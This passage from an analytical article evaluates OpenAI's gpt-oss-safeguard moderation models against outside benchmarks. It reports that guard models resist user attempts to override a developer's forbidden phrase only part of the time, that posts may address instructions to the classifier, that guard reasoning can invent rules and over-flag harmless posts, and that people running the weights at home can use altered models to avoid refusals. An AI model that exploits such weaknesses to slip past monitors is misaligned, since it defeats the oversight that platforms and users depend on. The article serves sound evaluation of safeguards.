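The strict scoring makes all the models look worse than they would on a single policy, and it also magnifies the differences between them. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies it supplied. If there were ten, and mistakes on them were independent, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b's accuracy on each would be

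*0.463^(1/10) ≈ 0.93*,

while gpt-oss-120b's would be about 0.89. The real number of policies could be quite different, and mistakes are probably related, but a gap of a few points per policy could easily produce the gap of 14 in the table. The public datasets show smaller gains, between 2.5 and 4.2 points.

OpenAI names two limitations of gpt-oss-safeguard. Classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better, particularly on complex risks. The models also need so much time and computing power that a large platform would struggle to run them on everything. OpenAI has the same problem with Safety Reasoner, so it uses small, fast classifiers to choose what Safety Reasoner reviews, and sometimes shows users a reply before the review is finished. Even so, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing power in some of OpenAI's recent launches.

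Safeguard models often judge content from strangers, who might address instructions to the model. *CourtGuard* (2026) followed OpenAI's recommended layout, with the policy in the developer message and the content in the user message. This should protect the policy, because the models are trained to rank developer messages above user messages. But the safeguard models mostly follow that ranking less well than the original models. When a developer message forbade a phrase and a user tried to get the model to say it, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b resisted in 43.9% of attempts, compared with 66.1% for gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI considers this less important in a model that end users aren't supposed to talk to. The test doesn't measure whether instructions in a post can change its label, and I would want that measured before trusting the model with hostile content.

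### Outside tests

In *AdaGuard*, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) at the bank Capital One tested gpt-oss-safeguard-20b on policies they had generated for the test, and compared it with general models and their own small guard model. The second column below covers only the generated policies, and the third averages these with five public safety benchmarks.

| Model and reasoning effort | Generated policies (F1) | All six tests (F1) | Average time per item |
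|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, low | 86.7% | 90.5% | 8.1 seconds |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, medium | 86.6% | 90.0% | 22.1 seconds |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, high | 77.7% | 82.0% | 63.0 seconds |
| gpt-oss-20b | 85.9% | 87.4% | 17.1 seconds |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88.8% | 90.3% | 3.9 seconds |

On the generated policies, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b beat the original model by less than a point, far below its lead in OpenAI's test. The scoring partly explains the difference, since here a model only had to decide whether the text broke any of the policies. OpenAI's test policies may also have resembled the ones used in training, which would have helped the safeguard models only in that test. Google's Gemma 4 26B did better than both models without any special training as a guard.

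More reasoning made gpt-oss-safeguard-20b slower, and at the highest setting its accuracy fell by nine points. A drop that large suggests a technical cause, such as replies that ran out of space, as well as poor judgement. Either way, low effort is the better starting point for developers.

*BELLS-O* (2026) also found that the safeguard version outperformed the original model of the same size. The safeguard version detected 94.2% of harmful replies involving privacy and 80.7% of those involving sexual content, compared with 83.9% and 66.4% for gpt-oss-20b. The original gpt-oss-120b detected even more, at 98.2% and 92.2%, so model size can matter more than the extra training. These are only detection rates, which a model could raise by flagging harmless replies too.

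In *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025), gpt-oss-safeguard-20b protected against jailbreaks better than Llama Guard, Meta's fixed-category classifier, but less well than a model trained to draft an answer and check it before replying.

### Not knowing the policy, or applying it badly

gpt-oss can mishandle a request because it misremembers the policy, or because it remembers the policy and applies it badly. Putting the text in the prompt largely removes the first cause. The remaining mistakes should then come from how the model applies the rules, apart from those due to a vague policy or a wrong reference label.

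OpenAI's multi-policy test suggests that having the policy text isn't enough for a model to label content reliably. With the policies in the prompt, gpt-oss-120b got every label right only about a third of the time, and still less than half the time with special training. The test doesn't compare recalling a policy with reading one, since the original gpt-oss models presumably received the same policies as the others.

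A direct test would be to give gpt-oss the same requests with and without OpenAI's policy in the prompt. Outsiders can't run this test because OpenAI hasn't published the policy. The closest available comparisons use other models.

In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) removed the policies from a set of test cases. Accuracy fell by 12 to 20 points, as expected when a model has to guess a company's rules. They then restored each policy without the rule that the text had broken, which made "safe" the correct verdict. Qwen3-4B, a small general model, correctly changed its verdict in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, which was trained specifically to enforce custom policies, did so in only 36%. It apparently relied more on what it had learned to treat as unsafe, or on some other cue, than on the rules it was given. A model can have this problem and still score well on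 ordinary test cases, so gpt-oss-safeguard should be tested in the same way.

Tests on real posts gave similar results. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky by hand and gave several general models varying amounts of its moderation policy. Adding detailed rules to the category names roughly halved the share of posts that the models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. With the category names alone, the models had flagged too many posts. Llama Guard scored 0.14 on a random sample of posts, compared with 0.44 for the general model it was built from, and it still lagged when given the whole policy. Training on fixed categories seems to have made it worse at using a new policy.

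Even strong models make many mistakes when given the full policy. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on listing exactly which rules a conversation had broken, under policies of about 20 rules each. The best model, GPT-5.5, got the full list right in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent of each other. Its score fell to 35.3% when some rules created exceptions or extra conditions for others, and to 12.9% when the researchers rewrote the policies around invented concepts so the model couldn't rely on what it already knew about safety.

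Supplying the policy doesn't entirely prevent a model from inventing rules, either. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can contain made-up content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the model was given. *ConsisGuard* (2026) argues that researchers should therefore check whether a guard model's reasoning applies the policy correctly, whether the verdict follows from that reasoning, and whether the verdict is right.

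The evidence suggests that applying a policy is harder than recalling it, at least when the policy is long and has exceptions. If gpt-oss has similar trouble, recalling OpenAI's policy perfectly would correct only some of its bad refusals and bad answers.

### When reasoning is worth the wait

For familiar categories of harm, a guard model may not need to reason. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained the same small Llama model on the same data with and without written reasoning. It scored 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. A classifier about a third of the size scored 82.90 using roughly a hundredth of a reasoning guard's computation. When a reasoning guard regenerated its reasoning, its majority verdict changed for only about 5% of inputs. This resembles the early leaning that Princeton researchers found in gpt-oss-20b's refusals.

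Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, made a similar comparison at NVIDIA with a larger Llama model and found that reasoning helped more on custom policies than on standard safety tests. It raised average F1 from 0.845 to 0.878 on custom policies, and from 0.832 to 0.841 on the standard tests. Nearly all of the custom-policy gain came from one benchmark whose rules can contradict ordinary safety training, for instance by allowing slurs in a game. One sentence of reasoning was enough for the standard tests but lost most of the gain on custom policies. Full reasoning took about 171% longer than none, and one sentence took about 35% longer.

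Reasoning therefore seems most useful when a policy is unfamiliar or goes against what the model learned in training, which is the situation gpt-oss-safeguard is for. Similarly, Kazemi Rad and colleagues found that, for individual cases, reasoning improved one small model's score by seven to nine points on hard cases and made little difference on easy ones. By the end of training, when their model chose to reason, this corrected a wrong verdict about 23% of the time but changed a right verdict to a wrong one about 17% of the time.

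Models can also be very confident in mistakes they make after reasoning. In an example from *Reasoning's Razor* (2025), a model first gave a harmless message a 9% chance of being unsafe, but 99% by the end of its reasoning. A platform that can tolerate few false alarms would normally act only on the most confident verdicts, but this helps little if the wrong ones are just as confident. The paper found that reasoning improved overall accuracy but could make models miss more violations under a strict limit on false alarms.

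### The safeguard is optional

A company that hosts gpt-oss can run gpt-oss-safeguard on every prompt and reply, which restores some of the outside filtering that OpenAI gave up when it published the weights. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* made this easier for services with young users by introducing ready-made policies that developers can paste into the prompt.

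None of this constrains a person who runs the weights at home. OpenAI says developers decide "how, if at all" to use the model's conclusions. Someone who has downloaded an altered copy of gpt-oss-20b to avoid refusals has no reason to install a second model that blocks the answers, and if they did, they would write its policy themselves.
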